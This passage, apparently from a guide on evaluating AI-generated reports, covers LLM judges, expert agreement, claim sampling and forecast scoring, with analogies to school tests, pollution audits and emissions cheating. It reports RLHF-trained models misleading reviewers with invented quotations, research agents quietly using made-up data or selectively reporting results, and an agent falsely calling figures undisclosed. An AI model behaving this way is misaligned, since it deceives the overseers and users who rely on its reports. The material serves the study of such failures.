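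To decide what a complete report contains, Kumar had a language model list the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Idai, then reviewed and merged the results into 15 categories. They include casualties, displacement, funding, access constraints, and the report's own date and issuer. An LLM judge scores each category 1 if present, 0.5 if partially present and 0 if absent, and the report's completeness score is the average. A report with ten categories present, three partially present and two absent scores 0.77.

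On Idai, the best set of drafts scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three other judges scored the professional reports higher. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and more than half of the professional reports on the three main events were longer than that. When Kumar had 12 of the long ones judged in full, their average score rose by 0.056, many times the drafts' lead. The drafts probably covered the expected topics nearly as well as the professional reports did.

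The usual quality scores did not track even this. Kumar correlated three of them with the completeness of the drafts on Idai, Irma and Maria:

- ROUGE-L, the measure of shared word sequences, had no significant relationship with completeness on any of the three events, and its sign varied.
- BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in two texts, had a correlation between −0.43 and −0.47. More complete drafts looked *less* like the professional reports. Length explains part of this, but on Idai a correlation of −0.25 remained after adjusting for it.
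- A general LLM judge that rated usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility had a positive correlation on Idai and negative ones on Irma and Maria. None was significant after correction for the number of tests.

Research teams compete to generate situation reports in a shared task that ranks entries by the average of BERTScore and a similar metric. This ranking could favour less complete reports, although Kumar did not test the second metric or the competition's own reference reports.

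The completeness measure also had a weakness, which a check without any language model exposed. A program extracted the numbers from each draft and looked for them in the official reports of the same day. On the three main events, the drafts reproduced only 5% to 11% of the official figures. A draft could have a full section on casualties and displacement but omit most of the numbers a relief coordinator would need.

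The cause was the source material. The program found 85% to 90% of the drafts' figures in that day's posts, but only 14% to 20% of the official figures. These percentages overstate the overlap because the same number can refer to different things. When Kumar checked samples by hand, only 4 of 25 apparent matches for official figures were genuine, compared with 24 of 25 for the drafts. He also found that the posts contained 5 of 50 official figures the program had marked as absent. Applying both error rates suggests that about a tenth of the official figures appeared in the posts. A better model could not have recovered the rest from those posts, and it might have written a more convincing report that still lacked them.

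The drafts also included their own date, issuing organisation, report number and authority less often than the professional reports did, for every event and every judge. An office could add those details before publication, which would make a draft look more official without giving its figures a better source.

Here, similarity to professional reports could serve as the measure, and an LLM judge's rating or a completeness score as the audit. All three are based on the text, and none measures whether the figures came from a reliable source. Nobody had tuned the drafts to raise these scores, so the failure occurred without optimisation pressure. The evidence is limited because one person approved the categories and supplied the 100 human labels used to check the judges, and no relief worker assessed whether the drafts were useful.

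### Texas school tests and an independent test

In the 1990s, Texas used the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to reward and sanction pupils, teachers and schools. Scores rose very fast. The state set new questions each year, much as a developer uses held-out tasks, but the questions followed the same design, so teachers could prepare pupils for the format and the topics that came up most often.

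*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains on the state test, TAAS, with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils across the country. No Texas school gained or lost anything by its NAEP results. The paper found that Texas fourth-graders had improved in mathematics significantly more than pupils nationally, but by less than their TAAS scores suggested. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas had no such advantage. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking fast on TAAS, but on NAEP it was large and growing slightly.

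An earlier RAND team had praised Texas for its gains on the same national test. The two reports answer different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as directly conflicting. Texas pupils can have made real progress even if TAAS scores overstated it. Similarly, a report-writing system may have improved even if its score has risen far more than its quality.

Daniel Koretz and colleagues had already shown in 1991 how this kind of inflation works by studying a school district that replaced one commercial test with another. Third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year, then climbed back over the next four years. When the researchers gave the old test again to a sample of pupils, scores had fallen by about as much as they had risen on the new test. The district had switched from preparing pupils for the old test to preparing them for the new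 one. An *audit test* is a second test that nobody prepares for.

NAEP and TAAS cover different parts of the curriculum, so some difference in gains would be reasonable even if nobody had taught to the test. Finding an equivalent of NAEP for report writing is a larger difficulty. NAEP's designers know the right answer to each question, and schools had little reason to prepare for it. A public benchmark for reports would become a target as soon as buyers used it to choose between systems.

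### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested whether this arrangement produced honest reports and whether a different one would do better.

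Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine matter in smoke. Back-checks, which repeated the measurements, showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The plants' reported emissions and the audits meant to verify them failed together because both served the plants' interest in appearing to comply.

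Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The reform changed several rules at once, so its overall effect doesn't show how much each one contributed.

A developer that selects and pays its evaluators has a similar conflict of interest. It can stop hiring the strict ones, or publish only the favourable results. Random assignment and central payment would help with that, but not with an LLM judge's bias towards long reports, which doesn't come from a financial incentive. The back-check is even harder to copy, because an instrument can measure the concentration in a chimney but not the quality of a supplier-risk report. The pump maker could have a second analyst recheck a random sample of reports against the source documents, though this would catch false claims more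 easily than omissions.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Car makers obtained approval for diesel models by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Regulators could repeat the test, but if they used the same schedule, the car's software could detect that test too.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) revealed the problem in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and measuring their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on the laboratory test cycle. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural routes, so ordinary driving alone could not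 explain the Volkswagen results.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a car was being tested, using signals such as steering position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software switched on the full emission controls during a test and reduced them in normal driving. The agency said emissions could reach 40 times the standard and that about 482,000 cars in the United States had the software.

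Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas the result in the report-writing studies above could arise without anyone intending it. Finding no cheating code in a system would therefore not rule out the problem. Car emissions are also easier to check, because nitrogen oxides are the same substance in the laboratory and on the road, and one instrument can compare the two directly. If the pump maker sampled reports that purchasing managers had requested in ordinary work, it would avoid the weakness of a predictable test, but it would still need a way to measure what those reports got right.

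## How far can human experts settle the question?

The pump maker could ask credit analysts to compare the old and new reports. An analyst who has followed a supplier for years may know that it has only one factory and notice when a report omits this. The omission is unlikely to show up in the coverage score, and a judge with an incomplete rubric would probably miss it. Analysts also know which sources in their field are weak and which findings would change a purchasing decision.

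Experts' mistakes also differ partly from a model's. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from research reports against the cited passages. The researchers and an LLM judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. An expert audit can therefore catch some of the inadequately supported claims that LLM judges tend to accept.

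Experts are slow, they often disagree, and a convincing report can mislead them. These weaknesses also limit what developers can claim for their automated judges, because benchmarks such as DEER and DRBench Pro check those judges against human verdicts.

### Five experts, six systems and 600 pairs

The main part of the study by Hwang and colleagues, who work at the Allen Institute for AI, compared expert opinion with the scoring method of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 real questions about computer science. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four marks, and the overall score is their average:

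- *Coverage* is the share of required points that the report includes.
- *Relevance* is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to.
- *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The researchers hired five experts through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Four had a PhD and one had a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an expert read reports from three of six systems, including OpenAI's deep research tool, Perplexity and a system from the Allen Institute itself. The expert then awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs, and two experts judged each pair. Ranking three reports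 took 45 to 50 minutes. At the average pay of $31 an hour, the work would have cost about $10,000.

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting it as disagreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% when those cases get half credit. Half credit can't produce that figure, because giving it to all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise the total to only 77.5%. Full credit would produce it if those cases made up about 28% of pairs, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners on only about 17%.

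The automatic score agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time. Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that the score agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. But the score could have done better than 55.0%. Its agreement would have averaged 77.5% if it had matched both experts whenever they agreed and one of them whenever they didn't. On the pairs where the experts agreed, the score matched them only 62.4% of the time.

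### Rankings of systems and verdicts on single reports

The score worked better for ranking systems than for assessing individual reports. Hwang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the six systems, τ was 0.40 on all pairs and 0.60 on pairs where the experts agreed. For individual reports, the figures were 0.25 and 0.36.

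Averaging explains much of the difference. An expert who is tired or dislikes one report's tone adds an error to one verdict, and over 200 questions such errors largely cancel. Averaging doesn't remove systematic disagreements, such as the one over Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the score ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation rises to 0.70 on all pairs and 1.00 on the agreed ones. The researchers suspect that converting every report to the same format made Elicit's harder to read. But they removed Elicit after seeing the results, which makes the higher figures look too good. All these correlations are also rough, because six systems provide only 15 pairs to put in order.

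Agreement also depended on how different the systems were. The experts ranked the Allen Institute's system first and a smaller model trained for the same task second. When comparing these two, the experts agreed with each other 55.3% of the time, and the score agreed with them 43.4% of the time. For the first-ranked and last-ranked systems, these figures rose to 73.1% and 83.7%. A developer could therefore validate a judge on systems of very different quality, report high agreement, and then use the judge where it is much less reliable, to compare two versions of one system, as in the pump maker's audit.

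The choice of judge made little difference. Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51% and 58%.

### Questions from the experts' own research

An expert in computer science may know little about a particular question in the field. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller tests. In one, the four computer scientists each picked five questions close to their own expertise. In the other, all five experts each wrote five questions about their current or past research. Besides ranking the reports, they rated each one on the judge's four measures. This table gives the judge's agreement with the experts' overall preference and with their rating on the same measure:

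| Judge's mark | Near the field: preference | Near the field: same measure | Own research: preference | Own research: same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The overall score matched the experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near their field, but on only 57.3% when they had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles a generally competent researcher more than a true specialist. This is plausible because specialists have more specific expectations about what an answer should contain. But the tests had only 60 and 75 pairs, respectively, and the 7.7-point difference is smaller than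 its standard error of about 8.4 points. The second test also added the mathematician and replaced Elicit with another system, so expertise wasn't the only thing that changed.

Whether experts state a preference or rate each dimension separately makes a larger difference. The judge's coverage mark agreed with the experts' preferences on only a quarter of pairs, but with their coverage ratings on about 60%. Much of the apparent error came from comparing answers to two different questions. Separate ratings are therefore a fairer test of a judge, though they doubled the time per task to about 90 minutes. Agreement on citation precision hardly improved, probably because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. When the 15 researchers in the follow-up study checked the same claims as the judge, agreement on whether a citation supported its claim was 75%.

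Separate ratings also show how experts' priorities differ. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on citation recall and relevance. If the pump maker asks only which report is better, the answer will depend partly on which analyst it asks. With separate ratings, the firm can weight them by what its purchasing managers need.

Some disagreements disappear when people look again. Hwang and colleagues took the 20 reports with the largest disagreements and showed the experts 151 cases where they and the judge had differed on whether a passage was relevant, along with the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts insisted on their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. They switched to the judge's answer more often on questions near their field, and more often called the difference subjective on their own questions.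 This kind of review, called *adjudication*, separates real errors from matters of taste. But the experts knew which answer was the judge's, and they may have accepted a wrong explanation because it was persuasive. A firm could reduce this risk by hiding who gave each answer and showing the reasons for both.

Hwang and colleagues make three recommendations:

1. Developers should use overall preferences only to compare systems. To test a judge on a particular dimension, they should give people the same instructions as the judge.
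2. They should report how experts disagreed, how much the experts knew about the questions, and which systems they compared, because all of these affect the agreement rate.
3. They should choose experts to suit the purpose. A test of detailed content needs specialists, preferably ones who write their own questions, while people with more general knowledge may be better for predicting how ordinary readers will react.

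For the pump maker, the third recommendation means asking credit analysts whether a report's risk assessment is sound, and purchasing managers whether they can use it.

### Three meteorologists and 100 claims

Experts can disagree even when the question is narrow. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to write weather forecast reports for the United States. Part of the training score came from an LLM judge that compared individual claims with a reference report by the National Weather Service. To check the judge's labels, three meteorologists each labelled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or not addressed by another report on the same weather.

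Any two of the meteorologists gave the same label on only 46% to 57% of claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.21 and 0.31. In 10% to 14% of cases, one meteorologist labelled a claim supported and the other refuted.

The wording of the instructions probably caused some of this disagreement. A claim counted as supported if the report "directionally agrees" with it, which judges can interpret differently. For example, one generated report predicted intermittent precipitation in the Pacific Northwest and northern Rockies, while the reference mentioned light snow in the northern Rockies and predicted dry weather for most of the West. One LLM judge called the claim supported and two called it not addressed. Before analysts label claims about suppliers, the firm should decide how to treat such cases and test the rules on a few examples.

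The judge used in training, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the three meteorologists 37%, 63% and 57% of the time. The average is 52%, compared with 50% among the meteorologists themselves. Yu and colleagues correctly describe the two rates as comparable, but matching experts who agree this little is weak evidence of accuracy. They also point out that the judge rarely gave a label opposite to an expert's, but a judge that labelled every claim "not addressed" would never do so.

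The majority label of three LLM judges matched the meteorologists' majority label on 67% of claims, slightly more often than any single judge's label did.

### A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

An AI judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports written by an automated system. To check its verdicts, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had a different five judge each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of their verdicts, while two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

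Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does, but a judge could do this without assessing quality. Suppose that experts pick the longer report 70% of the time, whatever it contains. Two experts will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the longer report will agree with an expert 70% of the time. These figures are almost the same as those in the study.

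If experts instead pick the *better* report 70% of the time and the judge always does, the agreement rates are again 58% and 70%. Researchers therefore can't use agreement alone to distinguish a perfect judge from one that only measures length. They would need pairs where they already knew which report was better, or where the shorter report was better.

A judge can also exceed the experts' agreement rate just by being more consistent. If five experts split four to one on every pair, two of them picked at random agree 60% of the time, but a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with 80% of the experts' verdicts. The result is also uncertain because there were only ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

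### How noisy ratings lower a correlation

A low correlation between a judge and experts may be the judge's fault, or the experts' ratings may be too noisy to correlate well with anything. Psychologists have a formula for this effect, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that isn't random error. If the errors in the two sets of ratings are independent, then

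observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of judge × reliability of experts)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the judge's marks have a reliability of 0.9, and a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.42. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only about 0.52.

Averaging several experts' ratings makes them more reliable. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

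*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = 0.3 and the same judge as before, it gives:

| Experts per report | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The first few extra experts raise reliability the most. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 21 experts per report, so a firm with a limited budget may do better to have three experts read each report and spend the rest on more reports. The agreement rates of 55% and 58% above are not reliabilities, so they can't be used as *r* in these formulas. A firm would have to estimate *r* from its own experts' ratings, for example from the correlation between two experts' ratings of the same reports.

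The formulas count everything the experts' ratings have in common as quality. Suppose 30% of the variation in an expert's ratings comes from the reports' quality, 20% from a liking for polished prose that all the experts share, and 50% from random error. Two experts' ratings will then correlate at 0.5, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.83 for the average of five experts. But only half of the variation in that average comes from quality, and even with an unlimited number of experts the share would be 60%. If the judge also gives polished prose higher scores, its correlation with the experts will rise without it measuring quality any better.

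### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If reviewers share a weakness, a system can learn to exploit it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training score comes from a model that has learned to predict people's judgements.

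In one task, a small model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded when a program passed two simple tests, which stood in for the checks people usually make. Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more when they were right.

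| Task and scorer | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, scorer for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, scorer from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and consistent arguments, whereas the original models' arguments sometimes started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. The wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that the students looked for first, and some passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models to be correct, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

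Earlier work had found similar weaknesses without this kind of training. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people tend to approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and other studies that found the same for flattering and long-winded answers.

A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), disputes what the training experiment shows. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, which kept the model from learning to answer correctly. The scorers never saw the stories at all, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. When the researchers supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, its accuracy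 rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

They attribute the original result to the missing text, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must account for part of the difference. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but a rising score no longer came with falling accuracy. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had cut about a third of the prompts, but they would be surprised if that explained most of the effect.

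*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies also have to shorten texts, and say they withheld the stories from the scorer because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues don't challenge the finding that reviewers accepted more of these models' wrong answers. They also describe conditions that can easily occur in report writing, where a system may lack the facts it needs and a judge may see only the finished report. Kumar's disaster reports came close to this, because the social media posts they were based on contained only about a tenth of the official figures. If the pump maker trained its system to please a judge that never opens the suppliers'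 accounts, it would recreate the setup that Chandna and colleagues regard as a bug.

### More time and the source documents

The reviewers in the story task had little chance of checking the answers properly, because they had three minutes and the stories would take about 15 minutes to read, averaging about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words). They gave the wrong verdict on more than 40% of answers even before the models received their extra training. The answer key came from three to five people per question who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues treated their verdicts as the truth, so they too believed that human readers can be reliable under better conditions. But the people who produced the key had not read the model's misleading arguments.

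Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check something new. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Their tests were too simple to catch errors that the benchmark's own tests, about 34 per problem, caught. For supplier reports, this means opening the accounts and court records instead of rereading the report. Reviewers should also read the text around each quotation, because selective quotations misled people even when they had the story in front of them.

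Analysts could list a supplier's main risks before they see either report, because committing to an answer first may make them harder to sway, as with Zhou's LLM judge. But their lists will have gaps, so they should be free to add risks they find while reading, provided they check these against the documents. When the experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues ranked lists of points that a good answer should contain, lists written by people won 28% of their comparisons, while lists compiled by a language model won 70%. The experts were judging comprehensiveness, which may have favoured longer lists.

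With enough time and the right documents, analysts can establish whether a report describes a supplier's finances accurately and whether its conclusions follow, but they still won't know which suppliers will miss deliveries next year.

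## What can be checked without relying on a reader's impression?

An *external measure* is a fact about a report's accuracy or consequences that does not depend on a reader's impression. The pump maker could count how many statements match the accounts they cite, or wait to see which suppliers miss deliveries. A developer who knows the measure may still find an easy way to raise the score without improving the report.

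### Checking a random sample of claims

An analyst lists the factual claims in a set of reports, draws some at random and compares each with its source. Suppose the analyst checks 300 independent claims and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. One serious error among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

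Even when few claims are wrong, many reports can contain an error. If 1% of claims are wrong and each report makes 50 independent claims, 39% of reports will contain at least one error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, found a similar pattern in 1,440 memos that four AI agents wrote on 30 companies. A program compared 77,272 claims with the official filings that the agents had used. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

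Checkers also need to decide whether they are testing the citation or the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI report that gave the right number of Amazon shares but cited a page that never mentions it. The opposite happens when a report accurately repeats an outdated source. Under the instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), checkers give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and do not treat a page that fails to load as a contradiction. Testing the citation is easier. When two people checked 100 randomly chosen claims for Han and colleagues, their kappa on whether the source supported the claim was 0.80, far above the meteorologists' 0.21 to 0.31.

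A developer can lower the error rate without correcting anything. A report with 2 errors in 50 claims has a rate of 4%, and adding 50 correct statements about the supplier's address and history halves it. To prevent this, the firm can sample only claims that bear on the decision. Sampling the report's claims can't reveal omissions, so the firm also needs to sample facts from the accounts and court records and check whether the report includes them.

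### When the errors come from the same few reports

The 1% bound assumes that errors in different claims are independent. But claims in the same report often share a source, so a system that opens the wrong year's accounts may get a dozen figures wrong. The correction for judges with correlated errors also applies here, which means dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of claims from each report and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

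| How the analyst draws 300 claims | ρ | Effective number | 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of 300 unrelated reports | – | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 from each of 10 reports | 0.02 | 190 | 1.6% |
| 30 from each of 10 reports | 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 30 from each of 10 reports | 1 | 10 | 26% |

In the last row, each report is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the analyst has only ten observations.

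Errors cluster more in some systems' memos than in others. Codex, an agent built on GPT-5.5, made an average of 63 claims per memo, of which the filings contradicted 1.8%. If these errors had been independent, 68% of its memos would have contained at least one, but Luo and colleagues found errors in only 37%. Those memos averaged 3.0 contradicted claims each, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 in the other three agents' memos that contained errors. A firm testing Codex would therefore learn more from checking a few claims in each of many memos than from checking many claims in a few. Even if the firm checks only one claim per report, the results aren't fully independent if the system misreads the same company register every time.

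### Planting errors to test the checkers

If the checkers find no errors in a sample, they may have missed some. To find out, the firm can plant errors among the claims without telling the checkers which claims contain them.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists who checked reports in fields where they had published research. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of them altered to contain a realistic error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly. They therefore accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they wrongly rejected.

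The firm can use the checkers' detection rate to correct its upper bound on the error rate. If checkers find between 53% and 72% of errors and see none in 300 claims, the upper bound on the true rate is 1.4% to 1.9%. The firm can also estimate how many errors remain. If checkers find 30 of 40 planted errors and 12 natural ones, there were probably about 16 natural errors, of which about 4 remain. With only 40 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

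In the study by Huang and colleagues, the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successively stronger AI checkers. In the first round, they fixed 22.4% of their answers after seeing a correct AI verdict and were misled by a wrong one on 2.8%. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the claims again. The whole exercise took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, so a sample of 300 would take about 125 hours.

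Planted errors show only whether checkers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Checkers who learn the usual kinds may look for those and overlook others, so the firm should change the planted errors regularly and include real ones from past reports.

### Redoing the calculations

A program can recompute every total, ratio and growth rate in a report within minutes, so the firm doesn't need to sample. This can catch errors like one in a Codex memo, where a section on Home Depot's latest quarter lists net sales of $39.7 billion but sales of $52.8, $51.8 and $48.6 billion for three product lines. The product-line figures exceed the total, presumably because they cover the full year. Analysts can also compare a report's assumptions with its tables. Haque and colleagues found an AI report that assumed annual revenue growth of 8% while its table implied 9.9%.

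Recalculating a report's numbers requires the original data and rules for rounding and units. The checker in *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that runs experiments and writes papers, compares each number with the cited line in the experiment log. It allows a small tolerance and treats 0.12 and 12% as the same.

Recalculation cannot show that 8% was a sensible assumption. A system under pressure to avoid wrong figures may also give fewer figures. Codex stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the filings. The Home Depot memo described comparable sales growth as undisclosed, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

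### Defects that never reach the finished text

Suppose the pump maker's plan requires a search of court records in every country where a supplier operates, and the search in Poland fails, but the report still states that the supplier has no pending cases. The same sentence would appear if the search had succeeded and found no cases, so even a careful reader couldn't tell from it that the search had failed.

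Waks and Glocker (2026) argue in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* that a judge who sees only a study's files cannot always tell whether the study kept to its approved plan. Suppose the files lack a test result that one possible plan required and another made optional. The files are identical under either plan, so the judge must give the same verdict in both cases, although the study kept to its plan only if the test was optional.

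In a small test, they also took eight sets of study files, planted one defect in a copy of each, and gave the sets separately to 18 language models without the approved plans.

| Planted defect | Models that flagged it |
|---|---|
| The compared methods received different budgets | 17 of 18 |
| A claim went beyond the evidence | 17 of 18 |
| The study did not state how it had split the data for training and testing | 2 of 18 |
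| A required results file was missing | 1 of 18 |

The models found the broken comparison because the unequal budgets were in the files. If the files had left out the budgets, that defect would have been as hard to see as the missing data split.

A program that did have the approved plans caught all eight defects, but it was also given the rule to apply to each case, so the test does not show that programs are better checkers than models. Waks and Glocker wrote the eight cases themselves. They told the models to abstain when information was missing, and the models failed to report defects but never called a defective set clean.

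Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found such defects in two systems that carry out research and write it up. Both sometimes tested their methods on part of the data they were given, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. Both also chose which experiments to report partly by looking at test results. A language model trying to detect flaws of this kind was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the papers, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

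For supplier reports, the useful records would be:

- the plan that somebody approved before the work began, including which changes the system could make on its own
- every search and calculation the plan called for, with the ones that failed
- the documents as the system retrieved them, with dates
- a link from each claim to the passage or calculation behind it.

The list of failed steps is easy to neglect. If a plan calls for 24 experimental runs and 4 fail, a report on the other 20 can look consistent without mentioning the failures. The links save the most labour because, as Rasheed and Banerjee argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), the main work in verifying a report is tracing its claims to passages. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), automated checkers with a fixed budget could not verify 7.2% of claim records from a system designed to keep claims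 traceable, compared with 42% to 59% for other systems. A wider search found support for 22 of that system's 26 unresolved records, so the unverified claims were not necessarily false. The automated verdicts also need checking, since human reviewers kept only 14 of the 20 they examined.

A system could produce tidy records of work it never did, so separate software that the system can't edit should collect the records. Waks and Glocker point out that a system scored on how well it keeps to its plan can game the score by proposing a plan so narrow that nothing can go wrong.

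### Scoring forecasts in Deep FinResearch Bench

Forecasts can show whether a report's conclusions help anyone anticipate events, which accurate claims and complete records can't. They must be specific enough to score, such as "a 20% chance of missing a delivery by June" rather than "the supplier may face difficulties", which can't be wrong. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the supplier misses a delivery and 0.04 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. If 5% of suppliers miss a delivery, giving every supplier a 5% chance produces an average score of 0.0475 without any information about individual suppliers, so the reports' forecasts need a lower average than that.

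Haque and colleagues, at JPMorganChase, score investment reports against company results and share prices. They obtained 100 analyst reports from two research firms, covering 25 large US companies over two quarters. Deep research systems from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity then wrote reports on the same companies for the same dates. To make the reports comparable, the researchers had a language model describe how each firm structures its reports, then included these descriptions in the prompts.

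For company results, the error is the gap between forecast and outcome as a percentage of the average of the two. The analysts at Firm A were much more accurate than any AI system on revenue (an error of 10.6%, against 18.7% for the best system) and operating income (5.3% against 16.8%). They were far less accurate on free cash flow, with an error of 51.9%, against 9.5% to 18.5% for the AI systems. The published overall errors are 17.1% for Firm A and 17.5% for Grok, xAI's system, but Grok has the lower error in a plain average of the six items. Which forecaster did better therefore depends on which figures an investor needs.

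For recommendations, they counted how often the share price rose after a "buy" or fell after a "sell":

| Comparison | Analysts, 3 months | AI systems, 3 months | Analysts, 6 months | AI systems, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 64.5% | 51.4–72.7% | 53.3% | 61.8–76.9% |
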